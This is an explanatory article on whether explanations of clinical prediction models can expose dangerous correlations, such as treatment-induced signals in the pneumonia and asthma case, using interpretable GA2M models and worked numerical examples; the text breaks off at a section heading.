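# Can explanations reveal dangerous correlations in clinical prediction models?

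## Prediction models in medicine and what it means to explain one

Clinical prediction models use recorded data to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will have an event such as a heart attack. Many are accurate when researchers test them on past patients. A model that passes this test can still be unsafe for deciding whom to treat, because those patients were already receiving medical care that changed their outcomes.

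One proposed safeguard is to explain predictions, in the hope that clinicians who can see what a prediction is based on will notice a dangerous pattern before it affects a patient. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues that a black box, a model whose workings nobody can follow, may owe its accuracy to spurious correlations that stay hidden until they cause errors in practice. A spurious correlation is an association that predicts the outcome in the training data but fails or misleads where clinicians use the model. When a trained model relies on one, researchers call it a shortcut.

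### From patient records to a treatment decision

Researchers build a clinical prediction model from the records of past patients. Each record contains some measurements (age, blood pressure, diagnoses, perhaps an X-ray) and what happened to the patient. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model until its probabilities match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The model can use any pattern that improves the match, whatever its cause. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, give the example of a hospital room number, which can predict infection because one occupant may pass a germ to the next. A developer without clinical training may leave it in the model because it improves accuracy.

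Clinicians use the finished model as clinical decision support, which is software that gives them predictions or advice about a particular patient. Often a decision threshold links the predicted probability to an action. *Making predictions under interventions* describes how doctors in British primary care use a model named QRISK to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, if the risk is above 10%.

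The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. Surgeons who follow it accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, which makes sense only if the benefit of a needed operation is nine times the harm of a needless one. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere between 5% and 40%.

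A threshold turns a prediction into a treatment policy, but fitting the model doesn't test whether that policy is a good one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients needless radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die even sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, and the model separates them at least as well as before.

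### AUROC and log odds

"Accurate" in that example means that the model ranks patients well by risk, which is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 30% and 8%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 20%, 10% and 5%. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient at 30% ranks above all three survivors and the patient at 8% ranks above only one, so the model ranks four of the six pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.67.

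The AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though women at extreme risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in an external validation, which tests a model on patients from a different hospital or period than its training data. The 894 women in this validation were recruited after the developers had finished collecting their data. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC is high enough to label a model useful, because the measure leaves out the consequences of errors. It also leaves out the effect of treatment. The mathematical results of van Amsterdam and colleagues imply that high performance on historical data, even in external validation, does not guarantee that a treatment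 policy built on the model will help anyone.

Log odds are useful for interpreting a model rather than scoring it. Many models calculate risk in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability, because contributions to risk can be added on this scale. For a risk of 10%, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the log odds are −2.197. Adding 1 gives −1.197, which is a risk of 23%. For a patient who starts at 50%, where the log odds are zero, adding 1 raises the risk to 73%. The odds multiply by about 2.7 in both cases, but the risk rises by 13 percentage points for the first patient and 23 for the second. Bars of equal length on a log odds chart can therefore represent quite different changes in risk.

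### Intelligible models and post hoc explanations

An intelligible model, also called a transparent one, is a model whose whole calculation a person can read. A short list of rules qualifies. So does the generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied to hospital data. For a yes-or-no outcome its structure is:

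log odds of the outcome = baseline + a sum of terms for single variables + a sum of terms for pairs of variables

Each single-variable term can be drawn as a curve, such as risk against age, and each two-variable term as a heat map. The model contains nothing else, so a person who has seen all the graphs has seen everything that goes into a prediction.

People cannot inspect a deep neural network's reasoning directly, so they need a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes these methods as approximating a black box's reasoning from its record of inputs and outputs. The approximation can be wrong, sometimes deliberately. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) cites two research groups that manipulated explanations to hide a black box's unfair decisions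 behind a transparent model that looked fair. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings and build interpretable models from the start.

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) describes a trade-off between post hoc explanations and intelligible models. With a post hoc explanation, developers can keep whichever model predicts best, but they lose some fidelity, the match between the explanation and the model. With an intelligible model, the loss is in accuracy, which varies and can be close to zero. In predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.78 for both the GA2M and the best of the less readable methods they tried.

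Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model makes predictions for all patients, while a local explanation describes a single prediction. An intelligible model provides both in principle, but the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to review, so Caruana and colleagues examined its predictions for three patients instead. For one patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from 40 inpatient visits over the patient's lifetime (+0.31 in log odds) and 19 in the past twelve months (+0.30).

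That list is sensible to show a doctor, but it can miss a term that wrongly makes a group of patients look safe. It ran from the terms that raised the patient's risk most to those that lowered it most, and the figure showed only the first six. The misleading term would be at the far end of the list, or absent if the patient on the screen belonged to another group.

Much of the literature on black boxes concerns feature attribution, a post hoc explanation that scores each input's contribution to a prediction. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn over an image to show which regions affected the prediction. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used similar heat maps to see which parts of a chest X-ray indicated the hospital it came from.

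### Three sources of misleading correlation

A **treatment-induced signal** is a pattern in the data that exists because of the care patients received. QRISK3, a version of the cardiovascular model, is an everyday example. As van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Prediction meets causal inference*, QRISK3's developers started with people who were not taking statins and ignored any statins they began later. The model therefore estimates risk in a population where some people will go on to take the drug. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs the untreated risk, which is the probability of the outcome if the patient did not get the treatment. Since statins work, the untreated risk is higher than the model's estimate, and a doctor who confuses the two may undertreat. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* calls the underlying problem "treatment drop-in". In a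 starker example, the best known in the field, pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk of death because hospitals treated them so aggressively.

Suppose 20% of some group would die without treatment, and hospitals, knowing this, treat everyone in the group and bring deaths down to 5%. The data contain no error, and a prediction of 5% is correct as long as the hospitals keep treating everyone in the group. It could be used to plan how many beds to keep free. It becomes dangerous only when somebody uses it to decide who can go without the treatment.

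More generally, van Geloven and colleagues state that a model that does not account for later treatment is valid for new patients only if doctors treat them by the same policy as in the development data. Using the prediction to change treatment changes that policy, so the condition no longer holds. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review of one specialty, finds that most available models still estimate prognosis under the care patients happened to get, and warns against using them to choose treatments.

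A care-process signal is recorded clinician behaviour that reveals what the clinician already suspected. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For the white blood cell count, a routine blood test, three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal result at 4 am, but 93.0% among those with an abnormally low result at 4 pm and 91.4% among those with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either improved on predictions from age, sex and race.

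A model can predict fairly well from such signals. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained a model on basic patient and admission details plus the first day's hospital charges, which record what staff did and contain no test results. Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model with access to full medical records, though the comparison is rough because the two used different patients.

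They also describe how this can mislead. A doctor orders a test because she suspects something serious. The test comes back normal and she rules the condition out, but the model still gives a high risk because she ordered the test. The reverse error seems more worrying. The model may give a low risk to a sick patient whom nobody has thought to test, because in the records that patient resembles the healthy people who also go untested.

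**Equipment and site.** The third source is an artefact of the machine that made the measurement or of its location. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues collected, 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined images. A neural network could almost always identify the hospital from the image, so any model trained on both sets could have used this shortcut. Individual machines also leave traces in their images. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* reports that a network identified the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUROC of 1.00.

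External validation has a fair chance of exposing an artefact of this sort, because a new hospital has different scanners and a different share of sick patients. It is a much weaker check on a treatment-induced signal, because if the new hospital gives the same kinds of patients the same aggressive care, the misleading pattern will appear there too and the model will pass.

### What would count as evidence

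Whether explanations protect patients from such correlations comes down to three questions, which people often run together:

1. Is the explanation true to the model?
2. Does a reader recognise the danger in it?
3. Does failing to recognise the danger lead to harm?

Answering yes to one of these questions settles very little about the others. A busy clinician can miss the bad rule even in a perfectly faithful rule list. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* is about the opposite error, in which readers take from a truthful explanation information that it never specified.

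An intelligible model's explanation is faithful to the model because the two are the same object. To test whether a post hoc explanation is faithful, researchers need a case where they already know what the model relies on. The cleanest way is to plant a false signal in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation reveals it. Audits of existing imaging models are closer to real practice but give a less certain answer, because the auditors must show by some other means that the model uses a shortcut before they can judge the explanation.

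Published readings of transparent models show that experts can spot a dangerous term, but not how often they miss one, because unnoticed patterns don't get reported. To measure that, researchers have to show clinicians explanations of models with known flaws and count how many clinicians catch the flaw, ideally alongside a group that gets the same advice with no explanation. These experiments also have to account for automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when it conflicts with one's own evidence.

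Harm is the hardest of the three to establish. Causal theory can show when harm is possible, as in the radiotherapy example, but not how often it happens. A model's accuracy after deployment isn't a reliable guide either. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, where doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook, a rise in AUROC after deployment means harm if everyone used to get the treatment and benefit if no one did. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, therefore ask for clinical impact studies and surveillance after deployment in addition to external validation. Even a trial that found worse outcomes with a model than without it would not show whether a better reading of the explanation could have prevented them. To answer that, a study would have to vary whether clinicians saw the explanation and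 then track their patients' outcomes.

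## What reading transparent models has revealed, from the pneumonia case onward

The best-known dangerous correlation in a clinical prediction model comes from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s. The researchers wanted to identify patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) who could safely recover at home, which was far cheaper than a hospital stay and more comfortable. But about one in ten hospital patients with pneumonia died, so the researchers needed a model that would hardly ever classify a patient who was going to die as low-risk.

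In the usual version of the story, one of the project's models contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The team then gave up its most accurate model, a neural network, because it feared the network had learned the same thing. This account comes from Caruana, who had worked on the project and published it with colleagues about twenty years later. But the project's own papers, from 1995, 1997 and 2005, do not include the asthma rule, and they complicate the story.

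### Rules learned from hospital patients

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Their data covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. For each patient, the project's clinicians picked 47 facts that an emergency department doctor would normally have, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the rule learner on 9,847 patients and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

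The program first generated many if-then rules that fitted the training data. One rule predicted low risk for any patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. A second program then chose a subset of the rules. When the chosen rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strength of the rules on each side, and it predicted high risk when no rule applied.

To make the choice of rules cautious, the researchers specified how much worse it was to classify a patient who died as low-risk than to classify a survivor as high-risk. When they treated the first error as 30 times worse, the chosen rules classified 1,521 of the test patients, about 35%, as low-risk. Of those, 15 died, a death rate of 1%, which was roughly what the project's clinicians were willing to accept.

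But all of these patients were in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model trained on such data relies on the assumption that people who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. Two years later, in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) made the same assumption and explained why they needed it. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly sent patients home or to hospital, but sending severely ill people home would be unethical. So the researchers recognized the general danger from how the data were collected, without reading any model. Reading a model revealed a specific group of patients for whom the assumption looked false.

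The 1997 paper compared eight kinds of model on the same 14,199 patients. Among the 10% to 60% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The models differed much more in how easily a person could read them. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for this kind of prediction, gives each variable a weight and adds up the weights in log odds. One version needed nine variables and ten numbers, few enough to fit on a sheet of paper. The neural network had about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues noted that it was hard to see what such a network had learned or to add medical knowledge to it. The rule-based models were readable in principle, but they contained 90 to 427 rules each.

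### The asthma rule and the neural network

Caruana and colleagues describe a rule that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. They attribute this pattern, which was present in the data, to hospitals usually sending these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to admit would send people with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

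The team was planning a clinical trial in which a model would help doctors decide which patients to admit, and the neural network was a strong candidate because of its accuracy. Caruana and colleagues list several ways the team could have fixed the asthma problem in the network, such as retraining it without the asthma variable or without the asthmatic patients. The team worried more about patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression.

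The researchers saw the asthma pattern in the rules, not in the network itself, and presumed that the network had learned it too. The 2015 paper treats this as certain, while the lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) call it only probable. The team could have checked by giving the network each patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions, but neither source mentions such a check. The presumption is reasonable, but the case is therefore evidence about reading a transparent model, not about what a black box had learned.

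Like the rules, the logistic regression learned that asthma lowered the risk. The team could correct this because the negative weight on asthma was visible and easy to change. Readability gave people a chance to notice and remove a treatment-induced signal, but did not stop the model from learning that signal. The network harmed no patients because the team never used it to treat anyone.

The team also gave up less accuracy than the usual figures suggest. Caruana and colleagues quote an AUROC of 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. These numbers match results in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which studied a different group of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been at home throughout. It also used a different outcome, which included severe complications and emergency admissions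 to intensive care as well as death. The network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774, but a rule-based model scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network. Logistic regression also scored higher when trained on 1,200 patients (0.828) than on the full 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suggested that the way it selected variables might explain the drop.

This second dataset included asthma as a variable, but neither the final rules nor the final regression used it. The asthma rule therefore very probably came from the older hospital data, where the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02. Accounts that cite the asthma rule alongside the 0.86 and 0.77 figures are probably combining the rule from one dataset with the accuracy gap from the other.

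In the 2005 paper's test set, doctors following the network's predictions at a cautious threshold would have sent 394 of the 686 patients home. Five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with 1.8% of the 280 patients whom doctors had sent home. Since a hospital stay cost about $7,500 in 1994 and home treatment at most about $420, Cooper and colleagues estimated that American hospitals could save roughly $1.5 billion a year. Following the predictions might also have protected some patients. Doctors would have admitted 18 people who had been treated at home, three of whom had a dire outcome.

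However, 132 of the 394 patients had been in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done equally well at home, which would be badly wrong for anyone whom hospital treatment had saved. Cooper and colleagues state this assumption openly and call their results preliminary. But they don't discuss the asthma problem, and they recommend looking for the most accurate model possible. The practical obstacle they name is that hospitals did not yet record the necessary data electronically. Caruana co-wrote this paper, the project's last, so it is odd that it leaves out the safety argument that later made the case famous.

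### Did anyone test the intensive-care explanation?

Caruana and colleagues state the intensive-care explanation as fact but give no figures for it. None of the project's papers reports how many patients with asthma went to intensive care, or whether they were more likely to go there than other patients. The variables the project took from the older hospital data don't include intensive care. The later dataset recorded both asthma and intensive care, so a comparison was possible, but Cooper and colleagues did not publish one. The explanation is a sensible inference by people who knew the hospitals, but nothing in these papers confirms it.

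The low death rate has other possible explanations. Caruana adds in his slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Hospitals may also have admitted asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia as a precaution. Since the data contain only admitted patients, those mild cases would make asthma look protective even if asthmatic patients received no special treatment.

If intensive care was responsible, sending asthmatic patients home could kill them. If hospitals simply admitted milder cases, some of those patients would have been fine at home, though asthma would not protect anyone. A doctor who reads the rule can see that it is a bad basis for refusing admission, but needs other evidence to learn what produced it and how dangerous it is.

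### How a GA2M is fitted, read and edited

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a GA2M. In symbols, the model is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the baseline, the two sums are the curves and the heat maps, and g converts E[y], the predicted probability of death, to log odds. Basic logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms.

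The fitting procedure builds each curve out of small decision trees. A tree splits the patients at some value, such as an age of 67, and gives the two groups different scores. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, so a curve can bend or jump to fit the data. Caruana and colleagues repeated this procedure on 100 random samples of the patients and averaged the results, a technique called bagging. The spread among the 100 versions provides error bars for every point on a curve.

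After fitting the curves, the procedure ranks pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they explain, and uses held-out patients to decide how many to keep. The 46 variables in the 2015 study form 1,035 possible pairs. The pneumonia model included ten of them, for a total of 56 terms.

Finally, the procedure centres every term by subtracting its average over the training patients, and sets the baseline so that the average prediction equals the observed death rate. A term then raises a patient's predicted risk where its graph is above zero and lowers it where the graph is below zero. Centring also lets an editor delete a term without raising or lowering predictions overall.

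The age curve is a good one to practise reading. The overall death rate was 10.86%, or −2.11 in log odds. Being under 50 adds −0.27 to the log odds, which lowers the risk to about 8.5% for a patient who is otherwise average. Being 86 adds 0.35, which raises it to about 14.7%.

If an editor deletes the asthma term, the model gives the same prediction whether or not a patient has asthma. The editor can instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but the data can't show how large the increase should be. Caruana insists that a suspicious variable should stay in the model, and the 2015 paper suggests why: retraining without a variable changes the curves of other variables correlated with it. If the researchers removed asthma and retrained, wheezing or chronic lung disease might absorb part of its effect, and the misleading signal would be harder to find. Keeping asthma in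 the model leaves most of the effect in one term, which an editor can change.

### What the pneumonia graphs revealed

The GA2M had an AUROC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The differences are small, but on this dataset the researchers lost no accuracy by choosing a model they could read.

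Most of the graphs agreed with medical knowledge. Risk rose steeply with very fast breathing, and a fever above 41.5°C added a full point of log odds. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and said that the two new terms needed further investigation and probably repair. The 1990s project had not recognised either pattern. The 2017 slides also describe a history of heart disease as suspicious. None of these sources reports that anyone checked these suspicions against treatment data.

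The heart rate graph had an odd shape, with high risk at both ends and a flat middle. The researchers investigated and found that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because the database had stored normal heart rates as zero. 91% of patients had a zero. Caruana and colleagues present this as a surprising discovery, but a footnote in the 1997 paper had explained eighteen years earlier that the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, so a careful reader could have found the problem without the graph.

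The footnote also casts doubt on one of the 2015 paper's interpretations. Blood urea nitrogen, or BUN, is a blood test that can indicate kidney damage. Most patients had a BUN of zero, and the model gave them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues took this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for people who seem healthy, which would make a zero a care-process signal. But a zero could also mean that a doctor had ordered the test and the result was normal, and the graph would look the same. In that case, the lower risk may only reflect healthy kidneys.

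A plausible explanation for a term is weak evidence that the term is safe, because such explanations are easy to come up with. In the heat map for age and cancer, the youngest patients with cancer had the highest risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that these patients had childhood cancers that doctors had been unable to cure by the age of 18. That could well be right, but if the oldest cancer patients had had the highest risk, a reader could easily have explained that too.

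### A model with more than 4,000 terms

A determined reader can review 56 graphs in an afternoon. The readmission model in the same paper had 4,456 terms, built from 3,956 variables, and reviewing them at one minute each would take about 74 hours.

For models of this size, Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance. They mention several ways to measure it, including the loss in AUROC when a term is removed and the largest contribution the term makes for any patient. The choice of measure could determine whether a reviewer ever sees a dangerous term. A term that affects only a few patients may be deadly for them but barely change the AUROC, so it would rank near the bottom by the first measure and higher by the second.

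Readers can misinterpret even a short list of terms. For one of the paper's three example patients, the six largest terms were all drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of its treatment, and they added up to 1.54 in log odds. Caruana and colleagues write that these terms triple the patient's odds of readmission, but they multiply the odds by about 4.7. If the model's designers can misinterpret log odds, busy clinicians probably will too.

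The readmission model also contained a pattern that depended on the care patients were receiving. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came to the hospital once or twice a week, so outpatient staff were already looking after them. If a hospital used the model to decide who could manage with fewer appointments, these patients would look like good candidates because their frequent appointments had lowered their predicted risk.

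### Different graphs, same predictions

Different sets of graphs could have produced the same GA2M predictions. Caruana illustrates this with the formula y = a·x + b·x. If a and b add up to 10, y is always 10·x, whether they are 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 100 and −90. Someone who looked only at the −90 would wrongly conclude that x lowers y.

A GA2M has a similar freedom, because a variable's effect can sit in its own curve or in the heat maps that combine it with other variables. The usual fitting procedure reduces the problem by putting as much of the effect as possible into the curves and the rest into the heat maps, but it's still a hazard for anyone who changes the model. In the pneumonia data, the age curve fell after 100, assigning less risk to a patient of 105 than to one of 95, probably because there were so few patients of that age. The drop disappeared when Caruana's group smoothed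 the curve, but smoothing can push the detail into the heat maps, where it continues to affect predictions. Similarly, someone who deletes the asthma curve has to check every heat map that includes asthma.

The fitting method also matters. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy Are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared several algorithms for fitting additive models to real and simulated data. Equally accurate models sometimes had different or even contradictory curves. Models that used only a few variables could miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups, which is a concern here because patients with an unusual condition are a rare group. The researchers judged tree-based additive models the most trustworthy overall.

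If one model rates a condition as dangerous and an equally accurate model doesn't, at most one can be right about the patients, even though each accurately shows how it calculates its predictions. A hospital that reviews only one of the models won't find out that they differ.

### Jumps at treatment thresholds

Some fitting methods hide features that should make a reader suspicious. In the pneumonia GA2M, the risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues thought the first jump might be related to retirement, which can change a person's insurance and activity. They suggested that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but warned that it might be an artefact of the model, since the error bars were wider at that age.

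They also fitted an additive model with splines, which are smoothly joined curves, and found that it missed detail of this kind and was less accurate. Logistic regression could not have shown the jumps at 67 and 86 either, because medical experts had divided age into ranges for it, and those ages fall inside the ranges 64–68 and 84–88.

In *Death by Round Numbers*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2022) fitted additive models to medical data and found that the risk of death often changed abruptly near round numbers that doctors use as thresholds for treatment. They also found that sicker patients sometimes had a lower risk than healthier ones, because only the sicker patients had received aggressive treatment. For instance, patients with moderately raised creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, were more likely to die than patients with severely raised creatinine.

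The creatinine curve has the same kind of cause as the one proposed for asthma, but it is easier to spot. A reader has to know something about asthma to question the asthma term, while a sudden change at a round number looks strange even to someone with no medical training, since nothing in the body is likely to change at exactly that point. The sudden change can also help doctors, because it may mean that patients just short of the threshold should be getting treatment.

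### Clinicians as editors

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models on screen. Users can change part of a curve and see how this affects the model's performance. Physicians have used it to investigate and fix models that predict the risk of pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In the formal evaluation, seven data scientists found the program easy to use and suited to their work. This is evidence that people can edit such models, but not that the edited models are safer for patients or that two physicians would make the same changes. Testing an edited model on past patients doesn't settle whether it is safer. If hospitals saved asthmatic patients with intensive care, a model that correctly treats asthma as dangerous will predict the deaths in the old records less well than the uncorrected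 model.

### Terms that nobody noticed

Nobody knows how many dangerous terms readers of these models have missed. We can get some idea from the pneumonia data, because researchers read models of the same patients more than once. The 1990s team included a pneumonia specialist and was worried enough about hidden patterns to give up its most accurate model. It caught the asthma term but missed those for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues later found with better graphs. There is no particular reason to think they found everything, and some of the terms they flagged may be false alarms.

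Asthma was a relatively easy case because the model linked it to a lower risk of death, when any doctor would expect it to make pneumonia worse. Treatment can also weaken the link between a condition and death without reversing it. In the pneumonia model, cancer raises the risk, as expected. If hospitals treated cancer patients more intensively than others, their risk without the extra treatment would be higher than the model's estimate, but the graph would still look normal to a doctor.

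## Why a correct explanation can hide the effect of treatment

Both terms describe the hospital records accurately, although the asthma term looks wrong to a doctor and the cancer term looks right. But both also reflect the care that hospitals gave, and a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without treatment.

### Observed risk and untreated risk

A clinical prediction model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome Y among patients with recorded characteristics X. The untreated risk is P(Y|X, do(no treatment)). Judea Pearl's "do" notation here means withholding the treatment from every patient with those characteristics, including those who would otherwise have received it. This risk can differ from the risk among patients who actually went untreated, because their doctors may have had reasons for not treating them.

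If the intensive-care explanation of the asthma pattern is right, asthma affects the risk of death in two ways. It makes pneumonia more dangerous, which raises the risk, and it prompts doctors to send the patient to intensive care, which lowers the risk. The model's inputs include asthma but not intensive care, so the asthma term combines both effects into one number. Withholding intensive care would remove the second effect and leave the first, but the term doesn't show how large either effect is.

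The combined number is the right one for some purposes. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original pneumonia model correct for health insurers, who pay for patients under the care they actually get, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The combined number is also a poor reason for giving more treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) points out that a high risk "under current care" doesn't show that more aggressive treatment would help.

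### An invented hospital

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 25% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care and 8% with it, and that doctors send 90% of these patients to intensive care. Their recorded mortality is then 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 25% = 9.7%, compared with 11% for other patients. For simplicity, suppose also that the other patients would do equally well at home, and that an ordinary ward is no better than home for patients with asthma.

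A model with asthma as its only input fits both observed rates exactly. The log odds are −2.23 for patients with asthma (a risk of 9.7%) and −2.09 for those without it (11%), so having asthma changes the log odds by −0.14. Anyone reading the model can see that number, and any feature attribution that is true to the model gives asthma a negative score. Both explanations describe the model correctly, and both make asthma look slightly protective.

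Now the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. This includes all the asthmatic patients, and 25% of them die at home, so deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients rise from 97 to 250. The other patients stay in hospital, although they don't benefit from being there.

An editor who spots the problem can set the asthma term to zero. The model then predicts 11% for asthmatic patients and the hospital admits them again, but only because 11% is above the threshold. In a model with more inputs, a young asthmatic patient's other characteristics might lower her predicted risk to 6%. The hospital would still send her home, although her untreated risk would be about 15% if asthma multiplies her odds of death by the same factor as for other patients.

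To match the untreated risk, the editor would have to change the term to about +0.99, the difference between the log odds of 25% and 11%. The fitted model does not contain this number because it never estimated the 25% death rate separately. It pooled the few patients who missed intensive care with the many who received it.

### Removing asthma and retraining

If the hospital instead removes asthma from the data and retrains the model, the model can still learn the effect through proxies, variables that tend to occur together with asthma. Wheezing is a likely proxy, and we can use the invented hospital to estimate how much of the effect the model would assign to it.

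Suppose 10% of the patients in the invented hospital have asthma, and 60% of them wheeze, compared with 10% of the other patients. Suppose also that wheezing doesn't itself affect survival. Then 40% of wheezing patients have asthma. In the records, 10.5% of wheezing patients died, compared with 10.9% of patients who don't wheeze, and the term for wheezing in the retrained model is about −0.05. If the hospital withheld intensive care, 16.6% of the wheezing patients would die.

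The misleading term is now about a third of its former size, so a reader is more likely to overlook it. The term also lowers the predicted risk of wheezing patients who don't have asthma. If the records contained several such proxies for asthma, a flexible model could combine them to identify asthmatic patients quite reliably. Most of the original effect would then return, but the model would have no asthma input for a doctor to question.

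### Adding the treatment to the model

Another obvious remedy is to include the treatment as an input and set it to "no" when making a prediction. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, the model predicts a risk of 11%, which falls to 8% when the medication is set to "no" and everything else stays the same.

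Doctors prescribe these tablets to people who have had high blood pressure, which also raises cardiovascular risk but isn't included in the model. This is confounding, where a factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. The 8% may be a fair estimate for similar people who were not taking the medication, but those people were probably healthier to begin with, so it doesn't mean she should stop taking her tablets.

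Developing the model only on untreated people would not help, because it would still give about 8% for the same reason. Some researchers instead study only treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of prediction models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs or heart. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

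Newer kinds of model have the same problem. *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) trained a model on hospital records to simulate what happens to a patient with and without a given drug. The drug's simulated effect was in the direction pharmacology predicts in only four of ten comparisons. Insulin lowers blood sugar, but simulated blood sugar was higher with insulin than without it, presumably because doctors give insulin to patients whose blood sugar is already high.

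### The assumptions behind an estimate of untreated risk

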